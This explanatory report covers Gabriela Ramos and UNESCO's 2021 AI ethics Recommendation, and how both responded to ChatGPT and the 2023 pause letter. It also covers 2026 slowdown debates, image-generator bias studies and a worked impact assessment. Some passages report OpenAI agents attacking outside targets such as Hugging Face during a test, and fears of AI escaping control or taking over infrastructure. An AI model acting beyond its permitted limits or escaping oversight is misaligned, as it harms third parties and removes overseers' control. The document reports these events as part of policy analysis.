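# Gabriela Ramos and UNESCO's response to ChatGPT and generative AI in 2023

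## What had UNESCO already agreed on AI when ChatGPT appeared, and what was Ramos's part?

The member states of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted a set of ethical standards for AI, the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), in November 2021, a year before the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, four months after that release, UNESCO called on governments to put the Recommendation into practice without delay. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, and its Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, Gabriela Ramos, voiced the call. Ramos ran the department in charge of the Recommendation.

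UNESCO is the UN's specialised agency for education, science and culture, based in Paris. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which dates from 1945, charges it with furthering peace through cooperation between nations and bars it from intervening in states' essentially domestic matters. It cannot license a product or fine a company. Its member states set policy in a General Conference, which meets every two years and where each has one vote. The Conference also appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and the Director-General appoints the staff.

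Ramos, a Mexican economist and diplomat, came to UNESCO in 2020 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies. She had been its chief of staff and its "sherpa" to the G20, the official who prepares for a summit on a leader's behalf. According to the OECD's *Ms. Gabriela Ramos*, she also led its initiative on inclusive growth and oversaw its work on employment and social affairs. She later asked who gains and who loses from AI, as she had with economic growth.

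### How the Recommendation came about

Work on the text began before Ramos arrived. The General Conference ordered it in November 2019. In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions, who wrote a first version by May (UNESCO, *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts*, 2021). Ramos began leading the AI ethics work in July 2020, according to the journalist Jennifer Schenker (*Interview Of The Week*). By then a public consultation was under way, and UNESCO received more than 800 responses to its online part. That July Ramos moderated a meeting on the UN agencies' joint comments for the experts, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*.

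Governments then took over the draft. Forty-eight member states sent comments, which the secretariat, where Ramos worked, incorporated in January and February 2021. Delegates from 102 member states met online in April and again in June. The April session covered so little of the text that negotiators spent another twelve days in between on 108 paragraphs and more than 300 proposed amendments.

The United States, OpenAI's home country, had left UNESCO in 2018 and attended only as an observer, so it had no vote on the standards that UNESCO would later present as an answer to ChatGPT. It rejoined in 2023 but announced two years later that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, according to Scripps News' *US leaving UN cultural agency UNESCO 2 years after rejoining* (2025).

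Russia raised the objections that mattered most for what followed. At its request, delegates added the words "on a voluntary basis" to the clause asking states to apply the text, although several thought this was obvious in a non-binding document. Russia also wanted to limit two planned tools to states that asked for them: the Ethical Impact Assessment, a procedure for examining a single AI system, and a methodology for assessing how ready a whole country is to govern AI. It also argued that the section on monitoring relied too heavily on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. Ramos replied that practical tools fell within UNESCO's mandate and that it had provided them for earlier agreements, always working with interested states. Both tools stayed in the text, and they were what Ramos could offer governments in 2023.

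Later profiles differ in how much credit they give Ramos. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos*, she "spearheaded the adoption" of the Recommendation, while in Project Syndicate's *Gabriela Ramos*, she "oversaw the development" of it. The rapporteur's account fits the second description better. Experts chosen by Azoulay wrote the draft and governments settled the wording, while Ramos and her team supported the negotiations and defended the mechanisms for implementing the text. The General Conference adopted it on 23 November 2021, by acclamation according to the World Economic Forum's *Gabriela Ramos*. UNESCO had 193 member states at the time. Accounts that give the number as 194 include the United States, which rejoined later.

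### What states and companies should do under it

The Recommendation does not give a single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology. It covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which is broad enough to include products that did not yet exist.

The text begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow from them: proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; public awareness and literacy; and adaptive governance that includes many parties. The longest part turns these into policy in eleven areas: ethical impact assessment;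 governance; data; development and international cooperation; the environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; the economy and labour; and health.

One example shows how the values, principles and policy areas connect. Human dignity is one of the values. Under the principle of human oversight, it must always be possible to trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. The policy area on governance turns this into advice that legislators write liability rules where they are missing and not grant AI systems legal personality.

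Most of the advice is for governments. They should introduce impact assessments, investigate and redress harm through strong enforcement, protect personal data, and prevent firms from abusing a dominant position in the AI market. Companies should set up procedures to find and prevent harm to human rights, tell users when AI provides a service, and test systems that may endanger human rights before putting them on the market.

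The Recommendation uses "should" for most of this advice and "must" in places, often where it refers to duties under human rights law or other international law. Some press coverage used stronger wording than the text. According to UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the Recommendation "explicitly bans" AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Its actual wording is that AI systems "should not be used" for those purposes, and it cannot be enforced against a government that uses them anyway.

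### What a UNESCO recommendation obliges a state to do

UNESCO's member states can adopt two main kinds of standard, conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, and states do not ratify it.

UNESCO's member states still have two duties, both procedural. Under UNESCO's constitution, each state must submit a recommendation to its competent authorities, normally the bodies that could act on it, within a year of the close of the session that adopted it. It must also report to UNESCO on what it has done, and the General Conference considers the reports. A government can meet both obligations by submitting the text to its parliament and reporting that nothing came of it. Azoulay described the arrangement fairly when the AI recommendation was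 adopted, saying in a statement carried by UN News that states were responsible for applying the text "at their level", while UNESCO would help them and ask for regular reports.

The session closed on 24 November 2021, so the one-year deadline for submitting the text was 24 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later.

### ChatGPT and the text of 2021

ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code in answer to a request. It is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many uses. OpenAI counted a million users within five days of its launch, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

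Neither "generative AI" nor "foundation model" occurs in the Recommendation, but several of its provisions bear directly on a chatbot:

- People should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or with an AI system that imitates one, and should be able to refuse and ask for a human instead.
- Governments should make developers disclose and combat stereotyping in what their systems produce, and should ensure that training data do not foster prejudice or the spread of disinformation.
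- Governments should assess how AI affects the owners of works that developers use to train it.

In a paragraph on guidelines for human-robot interaction, UNESCO's member states mentioned chatbots by name and warned of AI that manipulates people's cognitive biases.

These provisions may not settle much. A chatbot sold openly as a chatbot already meets the first half of the first provision. The second half, access to a human on request, suits a bank's help line better than a general-purpose assistant. The member states agreed to study the problem of training data and copyright, but they did not say whether a company may train a model on a novel without asking the novelist.

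A deeper problem is the principle of proportionality, under which an AI method should be appropriate to "a given legitimate aim". That test is workable for software that sorts welfare claims, but a foundation model has no single aim, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that users will do with it. The Recommendation's definition and many of its principles applied to ChatGPT, but governments would have had to work out most of the application themselves.

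### "AI in the Common Interest"

Ramos commented on ChatGPT within a month of its release, in an opinion article she wrote with the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Project Syndicate, which supplies such articles to newspapers, published it on 26 December 2022. Mazzucato, of University College London, is known for arguing that governments should steer innovation towards public goals, or "missions", instead of only repairing market failures.

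Ramos and Mazzucato (2022) began *AI in the common interest* with the year's technology news. Elon Musk had bought Twitter and dismissed most of its content moderators, with AI to take over their work. Researchers at Meta had built a program that beat most humans at the strategy game Diplomacy. Officials in Shenzhen were tracking flows of people and traffic using digital copies of thousands of connected devices. And because of ChatGPT, many people were announcing the end of the college essay. Ramos and Mazzucato argued that in all these cases companies and officials were using technology "in a vacuum", with nobody clearly in charge.

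They acknowledged that AI could improve farming, energy use and medical diagnosis, but expected that without effective rules it would widen old inequalities and create new ones. They pointed to robots that had picked up racist and sexist behaviour in an experiment, welfare algorithms that might turn away families in need, and governments that already used facial recognition to watch dissidents.

They next argued that a few firms in a few places dominated AI and the data it relies on, noting that China and the United States had accounted for 80 per cent of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021. That figure supports the claim about countries, but they gave no figure to show how few the firms were. They added that public money had also paid for much of the progress, which they believed gave the public a claim on the rewards and governments a reason to attach conditions to their funding.

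The case for acting early rests on a comparison with the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. The authors argued that when the state leaves markets to themselves, taxpayers end up paying for the rescue, at high cost and with lasting social damage. They doubted that intervening afterwards (*ex post*) would be enough with AI, because developers were often surprised by what their own systems could do. The case depends most on this step, which is also the least developed. The 2008 crisis is a reasonable parallel for lightly regulated firms whose losses fall on everyone else, but a virus is not the product of such a firm. For the claim that AI might be beyond repair, the authors relied on a single remark in *The Economist* about surprised developers. Surprise is a good reason to test a system before release, but it does not by itself show that the damage would be irreversible.

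Ramos and Mazzucato concluded from this that "the era of light-touch self-regulation must end". They named the Recommendation as a framework for public oversight, alongside the AI Bill of Rights that President Biden's administration had proposed and the rules the European Union was preparing. They also argued that governments had outsourced so much that they were losing the ability to build or even supervise sensitive systems, and that companies could easily capture the agenda in a partnership with a weak public body. They wanted investment in public expertise, common technical protocols across ministries, and a duty on large technology companies to be more open. They expected the private sector to join in once sound regulation and capable governments were in place, but gave no evidence for this.

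The second conclusion is more important than its late position in the article suggests. A text that countries apply voluntarily cannot end self-regulation among companies. Only national law can do that, and a government without the staff to understand an AI system will struggle to write or enforce such a law.

The article appeared three months before the open letter and UNESCO's call of March 2023, so Ramos was already demanding binding rules before that spring's alarm. But only one sentence of it is about ChatGPT, and the harms that she and Mazzucato described came mostly from older kinds of AI used to classify people, watch them or decide what they receive. They wanted governments to shape the direction of the technology and did not ask anyone to stop building it.

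## Why did UNESCO call for immediate implementation instead of a pause?

UNESCO's member states had already agreed on a text, and its officials thought the problem with AI was a lack of public rules and that a pause in training would not by itself create them. In March 2023, UNESCO only outlined this reasoning. Ramos explained it more fully a few months later and returned to the question in 2026.

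### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the pause letter in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one that outsiders could verify.

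The pause the letter proposed was narrower than some reports suggested. It would have left ChatGPT in service, since OpenAI had already trained it. CGTN's *UN urges AI ethics recommendation enforcement after GPT-4 pause call* (2023) described the pause as covering "the most powerful AI systems including ChatGPT".

More than a thousand people had signed the letter calling for a pause by 30 March. The best-known were Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the signatories also included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fox News and CGTN's description of them as tech workers was therefore incomplete. The signatories asked whether machines should be allowed to flood public debate with propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and whether anyone should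 build minds that might one day replace humans or escape their control. They did not want unelected technology executives to decide these questions.

Much of the letter concerned what should happen during the pause. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and developers to help policymakers speed up regulation. They also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of very capable systems and large stocks of computing power, ways to mark AI-made content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. Apart from the tracking of computing power, most of these proposals would have fit in the Recommendation.

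### UNESCO's call of 30 March

UNESCO responded on Thursday 30 March by calling on governments to implement the Recommendation fully and immediately. In the statement carried by Fox News, Azoulay described the need for stronger ethical rules on AI as "the challenge of our time" and said it was "high time" to put national strategies and regulations in place.

UNESCO claimed in its announcement that the Recommendation provided all the necessary safeguards. CGTN quoted Azoulay as saying so, while Fox News attributed the claim to UNESCO's press release. UNESCO also argued that industry self-regulation was "clearly not sufficient" to avoid discrimination and stereotyping (including gender inequality), disinformation, and threats to privacy, personal data, and human and environmental rights. Neither outlet reported that UNESCO raised loss of control over AI, the most dramatic concern in the letter.

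UNESCO did not say in either report whether laboratories should pause, and it had practical reasons not to. It could not stop a company from training a model, and the United States, where OpenAI is based, was not a member at the time. UNESCO's member states had all agreed on the Recommendation but had never agreed on a moratorium, so the Recommendation was the one text an official could cite in a useful response within days of the letter.

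The same day, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new commercial releases of GPT-4, according to CGTN. The group called the model "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". It was seeking a halt under existing consumer protection law, which the commission has the power to enforce. Neither UNESCO nor the letter's signatories had such powers.

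### "We do not need a pause"

Ramos (2023) rejected the pause outright in *Governing GenAI for all and for good*, writing, "We do not need a pause." The article appeared in the July–September issue of *Development Cooperation Review*, under her UNESCO title but with a note that the views were personal. The note only partly separates the article from UNESCO, since her passage on self-regulation and redress repeats the March announcement almost word for word. Her rejection of a pause, however, goes further than the press reports of that announcement.

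Ramos argued that the world instead needed a greater effort to make governments able to shape the technology fairly, because a global framework already provided "the necessary guarantees" for the most advanced foundation models and companies could not be left to regulate themselves. She also argued that people who thought AI was too fast-moving and widespread to regulate were mistaken.

None of these arguments explains why a pause would do harm. The passage's heading lists "AI pauses" next to "regulation myths" as things to fight, but nearly all of her arguments address the myths. A supporter of the letter could have accepted most of those arguments. Her conclusion also requires assuming either that the Recommendation made a pause unnecessary or that a pause would replace regulation.

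Ramos also attributed the calls for a pause to "tech industry leaders". Described this way, a pause looks like another case of companies setting their own terms, which would fit her objection to self-regulation. Her description fits the letter's first request, which asked laboratories to pause, and the leading laboratories' failure to do so supports her objection to that extent. But it leaves out the academics who signed and the signatories' request for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause.

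### Could the Recommendation provide the guarantees?

Having an existing framework was an advantage, because negotiating a new text among nearly 200 governments would have taken years. But by March 2023 the Recommendation was already sixteen months old, and the call to implement it immediately was a sign that many governments had done too little with it.

The claim that the Recommendation provided guarantees is much harder to defend, because a voluntary text does nothing for a person whom a chatbot has misled or defamed until national law backs it. A generous reading is that Ramos meant the Recommendation described the right safeguards, which governments would turn into guarantees. The rest of her article supports this reading. She wrote that rules and institutions still had to be created, that existing initiatives were "not enough", and that "bold public action" was urgent, all of which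 is difficult to reconcile with guarantees already being in place.

Ramos reported that UNESCO had examined foundation models in light of the Recommendation and found three main challenges for safeguards to address: the fairness and verifiability of the models' output, their effects on jobs, and their environmental footprint. The letter's signatories shared the concerns about false information and work, but they also feared that people might lose control of more capable systems, a risk UNESCO's list did not include.

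The Recommendation includes a principle of human oversight and advises against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI. But it treats control as something people decide to hand over, in limited contexts, while remaining responsible for the result. The signatories worried about systems that would take control without anyone having decided to give it up. A rule about who is responsible would still apply in such a case, but it would do little to prevent it.

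In 2023 this was a worry about future systems. In the passage on the pause, Ramos claimed that the framework covered the most advanced models, so it is fair to compare the framework with the dangers people expected from those models. She could reasonably have answered that discrimination and disinformation were already hurting people, but she did not make that argument there.

### Chemical and biological weapons

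Ramos relied mainly on a comparison with chemical and biological weapons to argue that AI can be regulated. She argued that people once said the same things about those weapons as people now say about AI, which some believe is beyond regulation because others will fill the gap if governments restrain the large companies. "And regulation has generally worked for them," she wrote of the weapons.

This is fair as history, partly because of the word "generally". The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical stockpiles in July 2023. But the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after ratifying the ban, and Syria's government used chemical weapons after joining the treaty against them.

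The comparison does less to support her conclusion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are binding treaties that forbid states to develop or stockpile the weapons, and international inspectors check compliance with the chemical ban. The treaties resemble a permanent moratorium much more than a voluntary recommendation on responsible use. If Ramos was right to dismiss the argument that others will fill the gap, she also weakened the case against the letter, because that argument is one of the most common objections to a pause.

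AI differs from these weapons in ways that make both a pause and regulation harder. Companies and governments want AI for its ordinary uses, and Ramos cited an estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. A trained model is also easy to copy. But training a new frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than software, so the letter's demand to track computing power mattered. The Recommendation contains no comparable proposal.

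### Are a pause and regulation alternatives?

The letter asked for both a pause and regulation, and the pause its signatories wanted as a fallback would itself have been a strict regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later in 2023 among people who all considered AI dangerous. They disagreed about whether a pause was possible or desirable, but there was some agreement that a successful one would involve governments banning frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, while smaller models stayed unrestricted or went through a regulatory agency.

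In the same article, Ramos wanted governments to consider agencies that would assess and license AI, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Such an agency would in effect pause each new product until it passed the assessment and received a licence.

The public also seems to see regulation and a pause as compatible. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have favoured both.

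Timing supported the signatories' case for a pause. Ramos wrote that the capacities of foundation models were growing at a speed "measured in weeks rather than years", but laws take years to pass. Even if governments sincerely implemented the Recommendation at once, the law would lag behind the technology. A pause was meant to narrow that gap, and governments could have spent the time on the measures that Ramos recommended. Six months would have been far too short for most of those measures, which is a weakness of the letter but hardly a reason to prefer no pause.

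Other objections to a pause are better than the ones Ramos used. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the AI companies that would have had to stop. He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for the risks of later systems was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a serious point about technical research, but it is weaker against the letter's other purpose, since a regulatory authority can recruit staff and write rules whether or not the current models are dangerous.

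A National University of Singapore commentary on a later Anthropic report objects that a pause is "merely a deferral" without criteria for resuming development and someone to verify them. The same criticism could be made of the 2023 letter, which set a minimum length for the pause and described work to be done but did not say how much of that work had to be finished.

Some critics also dispute the danger itself. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, partly because AI systems might improve themselves beyond human control. The Internet Governance Project responded in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) by citing its own research against the idea that such self-improvement would produce an autonomous, all-powerful system. Anyone who agrees has little reason to want a pause and good reason to focus on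 the harms UNESCO named.

*We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and on companies' safety policies, distinguishes the options more carefully than either the letter or Ramos did. It argues that a moratorium on large training runs would probably be good if it were enacted by US law, had broad public support and lasted until there was a convincing way to bound the risks. It considers partial pauses much harder to judge, and it calls rules that restrict the deployment of large language models but not their training "totally mis-aimed". That criticism challenges Ramos's main demand in 2023, which was that companies test AI for safety before putting it on the market.

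### The argument returns in 2026

By September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading laboratory, was asking for a slowdown himself. One reason he gave in his essay was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

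Amodei did not propose to stop training. Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its work, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and they would need government support to do this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed the call, according to Arab News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown over 'superintelligent' fears* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that none of the three helped work out the details.

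Ramos, who had left UNESCO by then and was co-chairing a task force on how companies report on inequality, replied within days. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos (2026) starts with the escape of OpenAI's agents and adds that other laboratories had had similar incidents. She recalls the appeals of 2023 and describes Hassabis's work on an oversight body that would be a partnership between public authorities and companies. She accurately describes Amodei's proposal as slowing development until companies can credibly control their models, although the headline calls it a pause. According to the photograph's caption, the proposal is "a step in the right direction" but could have no effect if the US government keeps rejecting regulation.

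Ramos wrote in 2023 that self-regulation was not sufficient, and she still distrusted voluntary commitments in 2026. In her column *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos (2026) argues that democratic societies "cannot outsource the defence of their values to private companies". She also makes an argument that her 2023 case against the pause had left out. Governments control access to their markets, she argues, so even a country without an AI industry can influence how companies deploy their products.

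In 2023 Ramos saw no need for a pause because a framework already provided the guarantees. By 2026, if the caption is a fair guide, she welcomed a slowdown and doubted only that it would happen without the law behind it. This is a better argument than her earlier one because it no longer assumes that a voluntary text protects the public, and relies instead on regulation to make a slowdown last. It also shifts attention from UNESCO's many member states to the one government with authority over most of the leading laboratories.

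Others made the same objection to Amodei more sharply. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei's plan called for governments to make the outside evaluators compulsory. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

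The voluntary commitment in that second essay shows why Ramos's doubts were reasonable. Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After the 14-day promise, he changed the 50 to 85.

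The heads of three AI laboratories later moved towards what Ramos had asked for in 2023. By July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Laboratories would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. His proposal links testing to a possible slowdown, which the laboratories could coordinate if the body found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

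But the incidents of 2026 also showed a limit of testing before release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models involved had not reached the public. The damage happened while companies were developing and testing them, so an assessment just before launch would have come too late. The Recommendation covers the whole life of an AI system, including research, and a government could base rules on development on it. In 2023, though, Ramos demanded tests before a product reached the market, whereas the pause letter was about training.

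## What dangers did Ramos see in generative AI, and what guardrails did she propose?

Ramos wanted generative AI tested before release because she believed companies had given it to millions of people without first finding out what was wrong with it. Most of the dangers she named already existed in earlier AI. In October 2023 she sent a video address to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. According to the captioned record, IGF's *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023), she argued that the latest systems repeated earlier ethical problems on a massive scale and added some of their own. She had made many of the same points that summer in the article in which she rejected a pause.

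### The harms and her evidence for them

In that article, Ramos wrote that UNESCO's preliminary assessments had confirmed that language models can give people false or misleading answers without making this clear. OpenAI had only recently added a disclaimer to ChatGPT. She did not say how often such answers occurred. She was also worried that some companies refused to disclose what data they had used for training. Users have little to check an answer against if they cannot see where it comes from.

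Ramos took both points from a policy paper on foundation models that UNESCO published in June 2023. According to The Decoder's *UNESCO publishes policy paper on AI foundation models*, UNESCO suggested that OpenAI could disclose the whole dataset behind GPT-4 and make ChatGPT give references for its factual claims.

Ramos expected foundation models to reach workers whom earlier automation had mostly spared. Software and robots had affected low- and middle-skilled tasks, she wrote, whereas the new models could write, reason and analyse data. She was more concerned with managing the transition than with predicting which jobs would disappear, and wanted governments, companies and unions to organise retraining and a safety net for people who could not retrain. She also mentioned the "ghost workers", often in low-income countries, who work in poor conditions rating models' answers during training,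 but gave no figures on their numbers or pay.

Ramos did have figures for energy use, from Stanford's AI Index. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used as much energy as an average American household uses in 41 years, and BLOOM used the least of the four models compared. That is little energy for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. The energy consumed by people's daily use of a model may matter more, but she gave no figure for it.

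She considered copyright one of the new problems. In her address she pointed to lawsuits over whether OpenAI had broken the law by training its model on novels without their authors' permission. She had raised the issue of consent at a film festival in Mexico in August 2023, where she also asked who would answer for the social effects of a film made without a human filmmaker (Márquez, 2023, *Gabriela Ramos, Unesco*).

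Finally, she argued that a small group of companies and countries held great economic power over AI and was now gaining cultural power too. Her evidence was mostly about countries, as in her 2022 article with Mazzucato.

### The Black doctor and the white children

Ramos gave the forum examples of both gender and racial stereotypes. She described stories in which ChatGPT gave female characters less power and defined them by their looks and family roles. She also described an experiment with the image generator Midjourney. She said a Johns Hopkins researcher could not get a picture of a Black doctor treating white children, because whatever the prompt, the program showed a white doctor treating Black children.

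The experiment is real, but its result was different. Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens (2023) described it in *Reflections before the storm*, a commentary in *The Lancet Global Health*. Arsenii Alenichev worked for an ethics programme shared by Oxford and Johns Hopkins, and his co-authors were at Oxford and the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp. They wanted to reverse the familiar "white saviour" picture of global health. According to the Ethox Centre at Oxford, they prompted Midjourney 5.1, released in May 2023, for images of Black African doctors or traditional healers giving medicine, vaccines or care to sick white children.

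Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that the children almost always came out Black, and that the doctors were white in only 22 of more than 350 images, or about 6 per cent, by Alenichev's estimate. The usual failure was therefore a Black doctor with Black children. Ramos was right that the team could not get the picture it wanted from its requests for doctors, but she misdescribed what Midjourney produced instead.

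Other prompts gave similar results. Of 150 images of HIV patients, 148 showed Black people. Of 152 images meant to show African healers helping white children, 25 showed white men in beads and African prints, and one showed a Black healer with a white child. Midjourney could produce images of Black African doctors alone or suffering white children alone, but it failed when the team combined them, probably because it was trained on decades of aid photography in which the combination hardly occurs.

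Alenichev said he had not designed a rigorous study. He and his colleagues tried one version of one program and changed their prompts as they went. Users could also get around some of the bias. When the Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for images of elegant older Africans on a catwalk, it first produced ragged, poor-looking people, but he got what he wanted after giving it about 40 pictures of his own.

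### Bias and concentration since 2023

Midjourney 5.1 is long out of date, but researchers were still finding bias in image generators in 2025 and 2026. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, published in 2025, researchers used four generators, including Midjourney, to make 9,060 images of patients with 29 diseases. The images showed too many white patients across all the diseases, and some generators showed women with prostate cancer. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, from December 2025, AI images of specialist doctors differed starkly from the real make-up of Britain's trainees, with too few women among surgeons and too few men among obstetricians. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, a 2026 study of four generators, reports that they showed anaesthetists and intensive-care staff as mostly male and light-skinned, especially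 in senior posts.

These results support Ramos's general claim better than her own example did. They also show that the bias can go in different directions, since generators that make too many patients white can make nearly every patient in an African clinic Black. The bias also varies by product, which suggests that developers can reduce it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Overcoming AI’s diversity problem when creating images* summarises an earlier study in which Midjourney and Stable Diffusion made more than 98 per cent of surgeons white men, while 22.6 per cent of DALL-E 2's surgeons were not white. But all this work concerns pictures of health care, so it can't establish how biased today's chatbots are in text.

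In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) argue that cleaning up datasets offers only short-term comfort, because the stereotypes come from millions of real photographs and the history behind them. Their warning about the cause is fair, but a hospital choosing pictures for a leaflet would still be better off with a less biased generator.

Ramos's fears about the concentration of power have mostly come true. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, returns to her 2022 warning three years later and concludes that power has concentrated further, with a few companies controlling most of the best models and also the chips and cloud services that others need. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that people reach AI through search engines, browsers and app stores run by the same large firms,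 and that the United States never properly regulated those markets. However, non-profits, public research centres and companies have released capable models that anyone can download, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 needed less computing power than many American ones. More people can now use a good model without a large company's permission, but building the best ones still depends on hardware that few control.

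### What she wanted governments and companies to do

Ramos wanted companies to test AI before launch "like any other major product". She noted that developers often called their models experimental and that problems came to light only once the public was using them. She concluded that governments needed rules that apply before release and liability regimes for harm afterwards. She did not say who should be liable when several companies are involved. This is hard to settle for a foundation model because one firm trains it, another builds a product on it and a third may offer that product to customers.

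Ramos more tentatively suggested that governments consider licensing AI systems through an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), alongside stronger data protection authorities. Drug makers have to show the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. She did not say which AI systems would need a licence or what a company would have to prove.

Ramos wrote that a model should, at a minimum, give real references for its factual claims, so that users can judge whether an answer is true or biased and the creators of the material get credit. A language model can invent a reference as easily as a fact, or link to a real page that does not support its answer, so a tester would have to check both that the source exists and that it supports the claim.

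Her most detailed guardrail is the Ethical Impact Assessment, which UNESCO launched in December 2022 together with its readiness methodology for countries. (The Decoder seems to have confused the two, describing the country methodology as a check on AI systems.) In a leaflet, UNESCO justified such tools by saying that nobody can write a rule for every aspect of AI without stifling innovation. In her foreword to UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), Ramos complained that companies had released generative AI before giving full assurances about its safety. But UNESCO designed the assessment mainly for officials who buy AI systems, and secondarily for the companies that make them.

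### Taking a chatbot through the assessment

Suppose a city plans to buy a chatbot, built on a company's foundation model, to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. The assessment would go roughly as follows.

1. The city's team describes the chatbot, its purpose and its users, and whether residents can opt out. It states whether the product relies on an off-the-shelf model, for which UNESCO gives ChatGPT as an example, and what risks come with that model.
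2. The team justifies using AI at all, when a clearer web page or more telephone staff might do. It checks whether anyone could turn the system to social scoring or mass surveillance. A project intended for either should go no further.
3. The team names the person with final authority and plans how to consult the people affected, such as tenants, disabled residents and those who speak other languages.
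4. The team answers questions on safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and public awareness. It can send many of them to the bidders: how they tested the system, whether it is less accurate for some groups, whether anyone can trace the training data. The city has to settle others itself, such as who can overrule the chatbot and how a resident can complain.
5. The team lists possible harms and rates each one. Say the chatbot wrongly tells a family that it does not qualify, and the family never applies. The team might call this "serious", one step above the lowest of four levels of gravity, and its likelihood medium. It would rate the chance of repairing the harm as low, the level at which UNESCO places economic loss.
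6. The team writes down how it will reduce the harm and which extreme cases would justify stopping the system immediately. It could require a link to the official rule in every answer, pass doubtful cases to a clerk, and switch the chatbot off if weekly checks find too many errors.
7. After launch, the team repeats the exercise at regular intervals. UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish the result.

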